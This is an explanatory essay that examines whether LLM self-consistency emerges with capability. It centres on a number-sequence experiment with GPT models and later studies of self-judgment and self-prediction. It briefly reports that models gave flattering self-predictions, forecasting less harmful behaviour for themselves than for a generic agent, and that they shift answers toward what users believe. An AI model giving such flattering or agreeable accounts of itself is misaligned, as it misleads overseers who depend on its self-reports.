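# Does self-consistency in language models emerge with capability, without being trained for?

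## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Self-consistency is agreement among a model's answers to questions that should receive matching answers, whether or not those answers are correct. The claim that self-consistency "arises as an emergent capability without specifically training for it" comes from Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*. They put two separate questions about the same ambiguous number sequence to several models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and found that the more capable models gave matching answers more often.

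If they are right, models will become more reliable in this way as they become more capable, without developers having to train for it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. They point out that models still shift their answers towards whatever the user seems to believe, and they want developers to train for consistency directly.

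Inconsistency is easy to find. Mesut Cicek, a marketing professor at Washington State University, and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers, repeating each question ten times in identical words. For several hypotheses, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*.

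The same test shows why agreement and correctness need separate measures. Cicek's team ran it on ChatGPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and on GPT-5 mini a year later. Consistency over the ten repeats rose from 80.2 to 86.8 percent, and accuracy rose from 76.5 to 80 percent. But when the research did not support a hypothesis, the newer model gave the right verdict only 16.4 percent of the time, so its answers on those items must mostly have agreed with one another and been wrong. Press accounts of the study confuse the two measures. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* gives about 73 percent as the share of cases with consistent results, while The Brighter Side of News gives 72.9 percent as the share with ten correct answers out of ten. Ten identical wrong verdicts are also consistent, so the true share of consistent cases was probably higher.

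Bartsch and colleagues studied a more demanding kind of agreement, which they call cross-context consistency. It is agreement between answers to different questions in separate conversations, where the model cannot see its other answer. Within a single conversation, a model can see its earlier answer and simply fit the later one to it.

### How one model comes to give two answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model as, formally, just this conditional distribution over next tokens.

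A separate procedure, called decoding, turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the most probable next token. Sampling draws the next token at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. The choice of procedure greatly affects any measurement of consistency, even though the model itself is unchanged. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding produces the modal (most probable) answer, "yes", every time, while two samples drawn in proportion to the probabilities agree in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of cases. Bartsch and colleagues deliberately chose greedy decoding as a best case, but they warn that OpenAI's models were still not quite deterministic.

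Language models are usually trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training typically includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer.

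"Self-consistency" is also the name of a decoding method, which has caused some confusion. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 step-by-step solutions to each problem from a model and took a majority vote over the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Voting can help only when the sampled answers differ, so the method's success is not evidence that the model answers consistently.

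### Why disagreement was the natural expectation

Text on the internet comes from people who disagree, so a model that learns to predict all of it learns to continue the writing of people on both sides of a question. Bartsch and colleagues start from the worry that training on many speakers leaves a model expressing inconsistent beliefs.

Andreas built a toy version of the problem, an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes a set of statements A, the second believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that the author believes. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles, without labeling the authors. When he sampled new articles from the model, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and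 36 percent fitted only an author who believes everything. The model also represented the type of author internally, since a linear classifier could identify it from the model's internal state midway through an article with 98 percent accuracy. An article in the style of an A author therefore stayed in that style, but two articles sampled separately could contradict each other. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to have beliefs as a whole.

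Real text is messier than lists of statements, but the training objective points the same way. Pres and colleagues write it out. Fine-tuning on examples increases the sum

Σ log p(y | x)

over all training pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. Reinforcement learning increases a sum of expected rewards, again one prompt at a time. Neither sum contains a term with two prompts in it. An objective for consistency would need one, some function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) that scores two answers together, for instance 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not.

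Training on text prediction can favor inconsistent answers, in addition to providing no incentive for consistency. The sum of log-probabilities is highest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70 percent of the authors who take up some question say yes and 30 percent say no, and nothing in the context tells them apart, the ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Because it reproduces the authors' disagreement accurately, two of its samples agree only 58 percent of the time, as in the example above.

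Consistency could still emerge without being trained for. The same weights produce every answer, so a model that learns a stable regularity in the data once can apply it to many prompts. Pres and colleagues grant that training on one prompt at a time may produce globally consistent prediction if the data have the right regularities, the model is expressive enough, and the training data are broad enough. They doubt the last condition because developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain, and models are still inconsistent.

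### Two meanings of "emergent"

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, count at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models. Two of them matter for self-consistency.

In the untrained sense, a property is emergent if it appears without any training objective targeting it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes such behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Its example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, an ability nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated.

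In the threshold sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives this definition, and its graphs show performance staying near chance until models reach some critical size, then climbing well above chance.

Evidence for one sense need not support the other. Wei and colleagues describe a kind of instruction tuning that made models with 8 billion or fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) worse and helped only at around 100 billion. This ability had a threshold even though developers trained for it directly. Conversely, a property that no training objective rewards could improve a little with each increase in size, starting from the smallest model, and so have no threshold.

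Bartsch and colleagues claim that self-consistency emerges without being trained for. Their three models have average scores from 67 to 82 percent. Since all three show some self-consistency, the results do not establish a threshold at which it first appears, but the claim does not require one. The dispute over whether sudden jumps in ability are real or come from the choice of metric began with claims about such thresholds. Wei and colleagues list "self-consistency decoding" as an emergent ability, but they mean taking a majority vote over a model's answers, which began to help one family of Google models at 68 billion parameters.

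Scale is also distinct from capability. Scale is the size of a model or the amount of computation used to train it, while capability is how well the model performs tasks, usually measured by accuracy. Wei and colleagues note that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but used a similar amount of training computation, so even "scale" has no single measure. Rogers and Luccioni add that Meta's LLaMA models perform very well despite being much smaller than GPT-3, and that cleaner and more varied data can account for gains that people credit to size. Bartsch and colleagues mention scale and capability together, but they measured accuracy, on models whose training they say they do not fully know, so their result is best read as one about capability.

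### Three questions for every experiment

A high consistency score proves little by itself. A model that replies "7" to every question is perfectly self-consistent. Pres and colleagues expect a milder version of this if developers train for consistency alone: answers so cautious that they never contradict anything, and never help anyone either. They recommend training for helpfulness at the same time. For anyone who wants to test the claim of Bartsch and colleagues, three questions follow:

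- Does consistency rise with capability?
- Does it rise beyond what accuracy alone implies?
- Can anyone rule out that the developers trained for it?

At minimum, the claim predicts that self-consistency rises with capability. This prediction could easily have failed, since a weak model that gives the same answer to every case would be more self-consistent than a strong model that weighs each one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides recent evidence of a rise. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, some probabilities and some decisions. They then checked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers and read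 as its degree of belief, could predict the rest. For highly capable models the prediction ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and for less capable ones it did much worse. The number summarises what a model's answers have in common, so it could be high for a patient without the disease and still predict the other answers well.

Any such trend could be a by-product of accuracy. If a question has one right answer and a model gets it right in two different wordings, its answers agree, whether or not it has any separate tendency toward consistency. A model with 60 percent accuracy on each wording must get both right on at least 20 percent of the questions (60 + 60 − 100). At 90 percent accuracy, the minimum is 80 percent. A graph that shows agreement and accuracy rising together may therefore reflect only this arithmetic.

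One way around this is to ask questions with more than one right answer. The number after 2, 4 may be 6 or 8, so a model can give two right answers that are inconsistent with each other. Bartsch and colleagues chose ambiguous sequences for this reason. A score on such questions still needs a chance baseline, which is the consistency expected if the model's answers were independent choices under some stated rule. If the model picks evenly between two right answers, it agrees with itself half the time. If it picks one of them with a probability of 0.9 whatever the question, it agrees with itself 82 percent of the time and easily beats a baseline that assumes even picking, even though its answers are still independent.

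The hardest question to settle is whether developers trained for consistency. Bartsch and colleagues believe that ordinary pre-training and RLHF produced the agreement, but they allow that OpenAI may have trained its models with an objective for cross-context consistency. Rogers and Luccioni would apply a stricter standard, counting a property as emergent only if nothing in the training data could have taught it. They consider this impossible to prove for commercial models with undisclosed data, and they know of no method that could prove it even for open models. No result about self-consistency could meet that standard, since almost any large body of text contains authors who stick to their own opinions.

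A weaker test is more useful here: whether any training objective rewarded agreement between separate answers. Researchers can check this when a developer has published the whole training procedure. The check is cleanest for a base model, which was trained only to predict text. For commercial models, it has become harder since 2023. Pres and colleagues cite several recent methods that train a model directly to give the same answer with and without a misleading hint in the prompt, and outsiders cannot tell which commercial models were trained this way.

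## The ambiguous number-sequence experiment

To test self-consistency under ambiguity, Bartsch and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a mechanical way to tell whether two answers match. Earlier studies had used open-ended or factual questions, where it is hard to list the possible answers and to tell when two differently worded answers are the same. A short program can do both for number sequences drawn from a fixed set of rules.

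### One sequence with two right continuations

One example from the experiment is 7, 11, 15. The rule 4x + 3 produces this sequence, where x is the position in the sequence, so x = 1 gives 7, x = 2 gives 11, and x = 3 gives 15. Under this rule, the next number is 4 × 4 + 3 = 19.

The rule (3x) | 3 produces it too. The vertical bar stands for "bitwise or", an operation on numbers written in binary. A digit of the result is 1 if either of the two inputs has a 1 in that place. Since 3 is 0011 in binary, the operation turns the last two digits of 3x into 1s and leaves the other digits alone:

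| x | 3x | 3x in binary | After "or" with 0011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 0111 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 1011 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 15 |

This rule gives 3 at x = 1, so it fits 7, 11, 15 only if the counting starts at x = 2, which the experiment allows. The next number under this rule is 15 again, so 19 and 15 are both correct answers.

Suppose a model says in one conversation that the next number is 19. If it gives the rule 4x + 3 in another conversation, its answers match. If it gives (3x) | 3, each answer is correct on its own, but they contradict each other. The match depends on the numbers a rule produces, so (4x) | 3 is also consistent with 19, because it gives the same 7, 11, 15, 19 as 4x + 3. In binary, 4x always ends in two zeros, and turning them into 1s adds exactly 3.

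### Building the questions

All the rules come from eight templates, each with two constants, a and b, that range from 0 to 4. The names come from the paper, and the numbers in the last column start at x = 1.

| Template | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a·x + b | a = 4, b = 3: 7, 11, 15 |
| Geometric | (a·x)·b | a = 2, b = 3: 6, 12, 18 |
| Exponential | (a·x) to the power b | a = 2, b = 2: 4, 16, 36 |
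| Power | a to the power (b·x) | a = 2, b = 1: 2, 4, 8 |
| Bitwise or | (a·x) OR b | a = 3, b = 3: 3, 7, 11 |
| Modular | remainder of a·x divided by b + 1 | a = 2, b = 4: 2, 4, 1 |
| Indexing | whole numbers, leaving out those divisible by both a + 1 and b + 1 | a = 2, b = 2: 2, 4, 5 |
| Recursive | f(0) = 1, then f(x) = a·x·f(x − 1) + b | a = 1, b = 0: 1, 2, 6 |

Five values for each constant would make 25 rules per template and 200 in all. The paper reports 197.

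A search program then looks for ambiguous sequences. It takes every pair of rules, starts each rule from several different positions, and compares the two outputs number by number. It records the pair if the outputs agree over the whole length of the sequence and differ on the next number. For 7, 11, 15, it would find that 4x + 3 started at 1 and (3x) | 3 started at 2 agree for three numbers and differ on the fourth. A sequence is therefore ambiguous or unambiguous only relative to these eight templates, because with no limit on the rules, any sequence could continue in any way.

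The paper gives several different counts of its search results. It reports 57 ambiguous sequences and 140 unambiguous ones in one place, but elsewhere it reports 196 ambiguous sequences of two numbers, 76 of three and 140 of four. A later experiment uses "the full set of 40 functions" behind the ambiguous sequences. Part of the discrepancy may be between counts of rules and counts of sequences. Since 57 and 140 add up to 197, they look like counts of rules, and one rule can yield several ambiguous sequences from different starting points. That would not explain why there are more ambiguous sequences of four numbers than of three, when an extra number ought to rule out some candidates. The count of 140 for four-number sequences could be a slip, as it is also the count of unambiguous sequences. It is therefore unclear exactly how many sequences per model the percentages below are based on,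 but the number is somewhere between dozens and a few hundred.

### Asking the two questions separately

Every prompt began with an instruction that listed the templates and warned that a sequence may start at any position, so that a model could, in principle, notice that a sequence was ambiguous. Worked examples with their answers (few-shot prompting) came next, followed by the test sequence. One version of the prompt asked for "the next number and only the next number". The other, used in a separate conversation, asked for a one-line Python function that generates the sequence.

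One of the sample prompts in the paper ends with the sequence 4, 5. The next number is 6 under the arithmetic rule x + 3, but 7 under the indexing rule that skips multiples of three (1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and so on). To be consistent, a model has to use the same rule both times, although neither prompt specifies which.

According to the paper's text, each prompt contained eight worked examples, although the caption to the sample prompt for rules says six. The authors drew the examples at random from the same set of rules, and the two sample prompts they print contain different examples. This makes the test somewhat harder, since a model that has just seen several bitwise rules might lean towards a bitwise answer. They averaged over several runs to even out such effects, and used greedy decoding throughout.

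A program then scored each pair of answers by running the model's rule and checking whether it produced the original sequence followed by the number the model had given separately. A pair could fail because the rule continued the sequence differently or because it did not fit the original sequence. The score therefore partly measures accuracy, because a model that cannot find a fitting rule counts as inconsistent.

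### What the models did

Before testing consistency, the authors measured how well the models did the task itself, using the unambiguous sequences. They started with four OpenAI models. The oldest, davinci, is the original GPT-3 and a base model. The other three, text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, had all been post-trained. To predict the next number, a model saw four numbers and had to give the fifth. To identify the rule, it had to give a function that exactly matched the one behind the sequence.

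| Model | Rule correct (%) | Next number correct (%) | Self-consistent (%) | Random baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 6.00 | 20.20 | not tested | not tested |
| text-davinci-003 | 31.18 | 65.95 | 66.86 | 8.50 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 50.25 | 77.56 | 74.68 | 10.02 |
| gpt-4 | 59.05 | 78.64 | 82.22 | 15.22 |

The first two columns of figures come from the unambiguous sequences and the last two from the ambiguous ones, averaged over lengths of two, three and four numbers. The random baseline is the paper's estimate of how often a model with the same accuracy would agree with itself if it picked its number and rule independently and evenly from the valid answers. Every model beats this baseline by a wide margin, but the significance of that margin depends on whether an inconsistent model would pick evenly.

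Consistency rose with capability across the three models, but it tracked the ability to find rules more closely than the ability to continue sequences. From gpt-3.5-turbo to gpt-4, accuracy on the next number rose by about one point, accuracy on rules by nearly nine, and consistency by seven and a half. This is roughly what one would expect, because the score counts an ill-fitting rule as an inconsistency. The paper's claim that models "approach perfect consistency rapidly" as they become more capable seems too strong, since gpt-4 still failed on more than one sequence in six.

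In the table, text-davinci-003 found the right rule for only 31 percent of the unambiguous sequences but was consistent on 67 percent of the ambiguous ones, even though its rule had to fit the sequence to count as consistent. The ambiguous questions were probably easier. Some of them showed only two numbers, several rules would work, and any function with the right output passed, whereas the accuracy test accepted only one particular function. The accuracy figures therefore probably understate how often the models were right on the ambiguous sequences, and the random baseline is calculated from those figures.

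### Whether the models knew that they agreed

The authors also asked each model to judge, yes or no, whether its own rule was consistent with the sequence extended by its own next number. They call the share of yes verdicts model-judged consistency. If a model judged perfectly, this share would equal its actual consistency.

None of the three was. text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo tended to call their answers consistent when they were not. gpt-4 made the opposite mistake and rated itself well below its actual consistency, even though it was the most consistent of the three. The published paper shows these scores in charts, without figures. A set of undated working slides from the same project, *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, does give early figures, and includes davinci. They take the form of precision (of the pairs the model called consistent, the share that really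 were) and recall (of the pairs that really were consistent, the share the model called so). Dividing recall by precision gives the number of pairs the model called consistent for each pair that was:

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Called consistent, per consistent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 37.07 | 96.67 | 2.61 |
| text-davinci-003 | 91.25 | 94.21 | 1.03 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 95.04 | 98.11 | 1.03 |
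| gpt-4 | 97.42 | 82.16 | 0.84 |

In these early data, the two middle models overestimated their own consistency only slightly, and gpt-4 failed to recognize almost a fifth of its own consistent pairs. Its judgments were too strict, since the pairs it labeled consistent nearly always were.

The paper does not explain why, but the shifted starts may be the cause. The question does not say where the counting begins, so a judge that tries (3x) | 3 only from x = 1 gets 3, 7, 11 and answers no to 7, 11, 15, 15. The verdict would then depend more on how gpt-4 interpreted the question than on its self-knowledge.

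The slides also give a rough upper limit on davinci's consistency. It gave 2.61 yes verdicts for every pair that was actually consistent, and yes verdicts cannot exceed 100 percent of pairs, so at most about 38 percent of its pairs were consistent. That fits the upward trend and extends it to a base model. But davinci found the right rule only 6 percent of the time, so it may be inconsistent mainly because its rules do not fit anything, which is presumably why it was left out of the later experiments.

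The researchers also tested another kind of self-report, on which capability made no clear difference. They asked the models to list all the possible answers to an ambiguous sequence, up to five. The models seldom listed wrong answers, but they left out most of the right ones. The best recall was 0.41 for next numbers and 0.49 for rules. The oldest of the three models, text-davinci-003, had the highest recall, with gpt-4 close behind. The researchers suggest that text-davinci-003 had been through less RLHF and had retained a wider range of options.

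### Later models judging their own answers

Later researchers have run similar checks outside arithmetic and found a much weaker link with capability. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models. The researchers asked each model for an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept such as a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy. In a separate query, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was a genuine instance of the concept. They scaled the rate of disagreement so that 0 means none and 1 means the model was no more consistent than chance.

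GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so they contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This training can't fully explain the low scores, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 without it. Skill at using the concepts doesn't explain the ranking either. Of the models that Mancoridis and colleagues also tested on this skill, Qwen2-VL made the most mistakes, or tied for the most, on all three tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest on two of them. Yet Qwen2-VL was far more consistent than Claude, with a score of 0.13.

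A larger study came a year later. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, took ten models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had each produce something with a stated property, then judge in a new query whether it had that property. In one test the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to answer the question it wrote. To compare tests with different odds of agreeing by luck, they corrected each score for chance:

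corrected score = (C − p) / (1 − p)

where C is the observed rate of agreement and p the rate expected by chance. A test with two options has p = 0.5, so an observed agreement of 75 percent becomes 0.5.

On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. In another test, the model writes a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation and must later recognise the flaw. GPT-4o did this perfectly, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 scored −0.05, about what guessing would give. Standard errors are often around 0.15, much smaller than the gaps between Gemini and the two GPT models on the first test and between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the second. Across all 3,951 trials, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that performance on the original benchmark questions did not explain the differences in consistency.

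They also found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical errors that doctors had identified in earlier AI answers, even among models with equal scores on a medical exam. This pattern held only between models, since no individual model made more errors on the concepts it handled more consistently. The evidence is suggestive at best because the study covered only ten models.

GPT-4o was the least consistent model in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study it was close to perfect on several tests in which models also judged their own examples. The studies used different concepts and prompts, which was evidently enough to move the model from one end of the ranking to the other. Someone could probably choose a set of concepts to show either that consistency rises with capability or that it does not.

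A model that approves whatever it sees will also approve its own work and so look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig concede that they cannot fully separate this habit from real agreement. It may also explain the overrating in the number-sequence experiment, where davinci recognised almost all of its consistent pairs because it approved most pairs, including most of the inconsistent ones. *RankAlign* (2025) argues for a broader test, in which a model judges every candidate answer and not only its own, so that a model that approves everything would fail.

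### Predicting one's own answers

Predicting one's own answer is harder than judging an answer already given. An assumption in the working slides is that the two-rule problem requires such prediction, because when several answers are right, a model needs some knowledge of itself to be consistent. Laine and colleagues ran the closest test of this assumption. They gave models a situation in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked which rule the model would use. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in this test did only marginally better than chance.

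Binder and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the behaviour of the first. The first model made better predictions, although both had learned from the same kind of data, and the researchers took this as a sign that it had access to information about itself that an outsider lacks. Song and colleagues found no such advantage in judgments of grammar. A model's judgment of whether a sentence was grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on such privileged access mixed.

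The two most recent studies are mostly discouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve model configurations behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the model could see the exact test questions. But when they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions in view, the answers predicted the model's behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched the model's behaviour more closely, at 0.35. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro described themselves no more accurately than smaller models did.

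Blandfort and Pawar's test is the more informative kind because it includes controls that ask about AI in general. These controls suggest that the correlation of 0.24 reflects a fair knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave, although without them it would have looked like modest self-knowledge. The models also seemed biased in their own favour, since they predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

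Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested something closer to self-consistency by asking models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. Both predicted that their answer would stay the same if a short misleading statement were inserted. With the statement inserted, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92 percent chance that its code would call one of a list of standard functions, but only one of its five programs did.

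A model whose answers change in only 5 percent of cases can be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting no change, so Zeng and colleagues subtract the score such a fixed guess would get. By this measure, the 18 models they tested had some skill, but the ranking did not follow general capability. Some small and mid-sized models beat several of the strongest at predicting whether an edit would change their answer. Zeng and colleagues then raised the skill in three families of open models by reinforcement learning, so developers can train for better self-prediction directly. Even the trained models did not consistently show signs of introspection.

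None of this contradicts gpt-4's 82 percent on number sequences, because the assumption in the slides is probably wrong. A model can agree with itself without knowing anything about itself. If it favours simple arithmetic rules whenever it sees evenly spaced numbers, it will continue 7, 11, 15 with 19 and explain the sequence with 4x + 3, without having to predict its other answer in either case. The later work makes this simpler explanation more likely.

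### How far the result reaches

Without davinci, the trend rests on three models from one company that differ in many ways. Bartsch and colleagues describe them as a series that improved through better data, more human annotation, and new methods of training and inference. Almost anything that changed steadily from one release to the next would correlate with consistency just as well as accuracy does. Bartsch and colleagues also repeated the test on two of the models with different instructions, number bases and sequence lengths. This guards against some accidents of wording but adds no new models.

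Dropping davinci also removed the only base model, so the main comparison cannot separate what came from text prediction from what came afterwards.

Number sequences avoid the vagueness of ordinary language and require no factual knowledge, which makes the scoring clean. The authors warn that, for the same reason, the results may not carry over to questions people actually ask. They also regret not testing open models, whose outputs they could have examined in full.

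No one appears to have published a replication on open models or on any model newer than gpt-4. An exact replication may no longer be possible, since the study used the version of gpt-3.5-turbo that OpenAI offered from March to June 2023. But a new version would be easy to run, because the dataset and code are public. A family of open models in several sizes, each available before and after post-training, would allow a comparison that the original three models could not.

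## The same test with other instructions, number bases and lengths

The averages of 67 to 82 percent came from one set of instructions, with the numbers written in decimal. Bartsch and colleagues reran the test on gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo with different instructions, to see whether the agreement depended on the prompt. They also wrote the sequences in binary, to see how the same model does on a harder task, and compared sequences of two and four numbers, because more rules fit a shorter sequence. They conclude that their findings are robust to all these changes, although gpt-4 was consistent on at most about a quarter of the binary sequences.

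### Other speakers and other tasks

A language model can imitate many authors, so its consistency might depend on which speaker the prompt suggests. If a different prompt could make it imitate a much less consistent speaker, the original scores would apply only to the speaker that the original prompt suggested.

The paper describes two separate changes, one to the speaker that the model should simulate and one to the task. *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, the project's working slides, lists three speakers. The model had to respond as GPT-3 would, as GPT-1 (a much weaker ancestor of GPT-3) would, or as a smart human would. The slides report that no speaker or task had yet made a meaningful difference, and add that these results were early. The published paper prints no speaker prompts and gives no results by speaker. The caption of the relevant chart in Bartsch and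 colleagues mentions a "role prompt", but the legend lists only tasks. The published evidence on "speaker changes" is therefore really evidence on three versions of the task:

- The self-consistent prompt warned the model that it would have to give the other answer separately, and asked for a rule or number that would match it.
- The most-likely prompt asked for the most likely rule or number.
- The random prompt told the model to choose randomly if several rules fitted.

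The authors reasoned that if a model works out several continuations and then drops all but one, consistency should be highest with the self-consistent prompt and lowest with the random one. They found little difference between the three prompts, for sequences of both two and four numbers, and call this strong evidence that the task prompt does not affect the relationship between capability and consistency. They plot the results without giving the exact values, so it is hard to tell how small the differences were.

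The result for the self-consistent prompt is easier to interpret than the one for the random prompt. In these experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo was consistent on only about 40 percent of two-number sequences in decimal, so it had plenty of room to improve, but asking it to match its other answer hardly helped. This fits the idea that its agreement comes from stable habits rather than from predicting its other answer.

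The random prompt is a weak test because of greedy decoding. Suppose a model follows the instruction perfectly and, after 7, 11, 15, gives 19 and 15 almost equal probabilities. Greedy decoding always prints whichever number is slightly ahead. A model that ignores the instruction and puts all its probability on 19 may print the same answer. Telling the two apart would have required sampling many answers or looking at the probabilities.

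### Whether a model can choose at random

The instruction would probably have failed even with sampling. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked gpt-4o, a later OpenAI model, 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, at temperature 1 so that the answers could vary. It answered 42 in 78 percent of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of the calls.

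Their other tests suggest that the model interprets such a request correctly but cannot carry it out. When they told it to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with a probability of 30 percent, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction must have affected its answer. It gave the right proportions when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call. They measured error as the share of probability in the wrong place, where 0 is perfect. Across five such tasks, plain requests to sample had an average error of 0.52. Seven other versions of the request, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, had errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a description reduced the error to 0.03.

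*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of how researchers measure social bias, included a closer parallel to the sequence test. It had models choose between two people, for example a man and a woman, then again with the order swapped. Someone choosing at random would pick the same person both times about half the time. Models that claimed to be choosing at random mostly picked the same person more often than that, and explicitly telling models to answer at random changed their behaviour very little.

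Post-training seems to be a large part of the problem. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random whole number and calculated the probability they gave each possible answer, which avoids the noise of sampling. In all 15 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model was further from giving every number an equal chance. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance for Google's gemma-3-4b rose from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967, because the tuned version put practically all its probability on 17. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had already found the same tendency by sampling. Even post-trained models with 70 billion parameters leaned strongly towards 7, while their base models were much closer to an even spread. Bartsch and colleagues gave the random prompt only to post-trained models, the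 kind least likely to be able to follow it.

According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), sufficiently powerful models can produce fairly good random numbers by using a software tool or by working through a random-number algorithm. They still need a starting value (a seed) that changes with each call. The 2023 prompts allowed none of this because they asked for only a number or a function.

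Picking random numbers is a different task from choosing among rules, so these studies can't show directly how gpt-4 responded to the prompt in 2023. But they make it likely that "choose randomly" had almost no effect on its choices. If so, its consistency would have stayed the same however many continuations it had worked out, and the paper's argument from the unchanged scores fails. Those scores do show that the agreement did not depend on being requested in the prompt.

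### The same sequences in binary

The models in the main comparison differ in training as well as capability, so either could explain a difference in consistency. Writing the numbers in binary addresses this by making the task harder for a given model without changing its training. If consistency depends on capability at the task, it should be lower in binary.

In Python's binary notation, which puts "0b" in front of each number, 7, 11, 15 becomes 0b111, 0b1011, 0b1111. The next number is 0b10011 (19) under the rule 4x + 3 and 0b1111 (15) under (3x) | 3. The rule the model wrote also had to produce binary output.

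The appendix sorts the pairs of answers in two ways. A rule is correct if it produces the sequence that the model saw. A pair is consistent if the rule's next number is the same as the number the model gave separately. An incorrect rule can therefore belong to a consistent pair. The rule 3x + 7 gives 10, 13, 16, 19, so it does not fit 7, 11, 15, but it agrees with a next number of 19. These are the full results, with a last column that adds up the two kinds of consistent pair:

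| Model | Base | Length | Correct, consistent | Correct, inconsistent | Incorrect, consistent | Incorrect, inconsistent | Consistent in all (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 10 | 4 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 72 |
| gpt-4 | 10 | 2 | 88 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 88 |
| gpt-4 | 2 | 4 | 23 | 4 | 2 | 72 | 25 |
| gpt-4 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 15 | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10 | 4 | 65 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 67 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10 | 2 | 38 | 16 | 2 | 44 | 40 |
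| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 84 | 11 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 81 | 11 |

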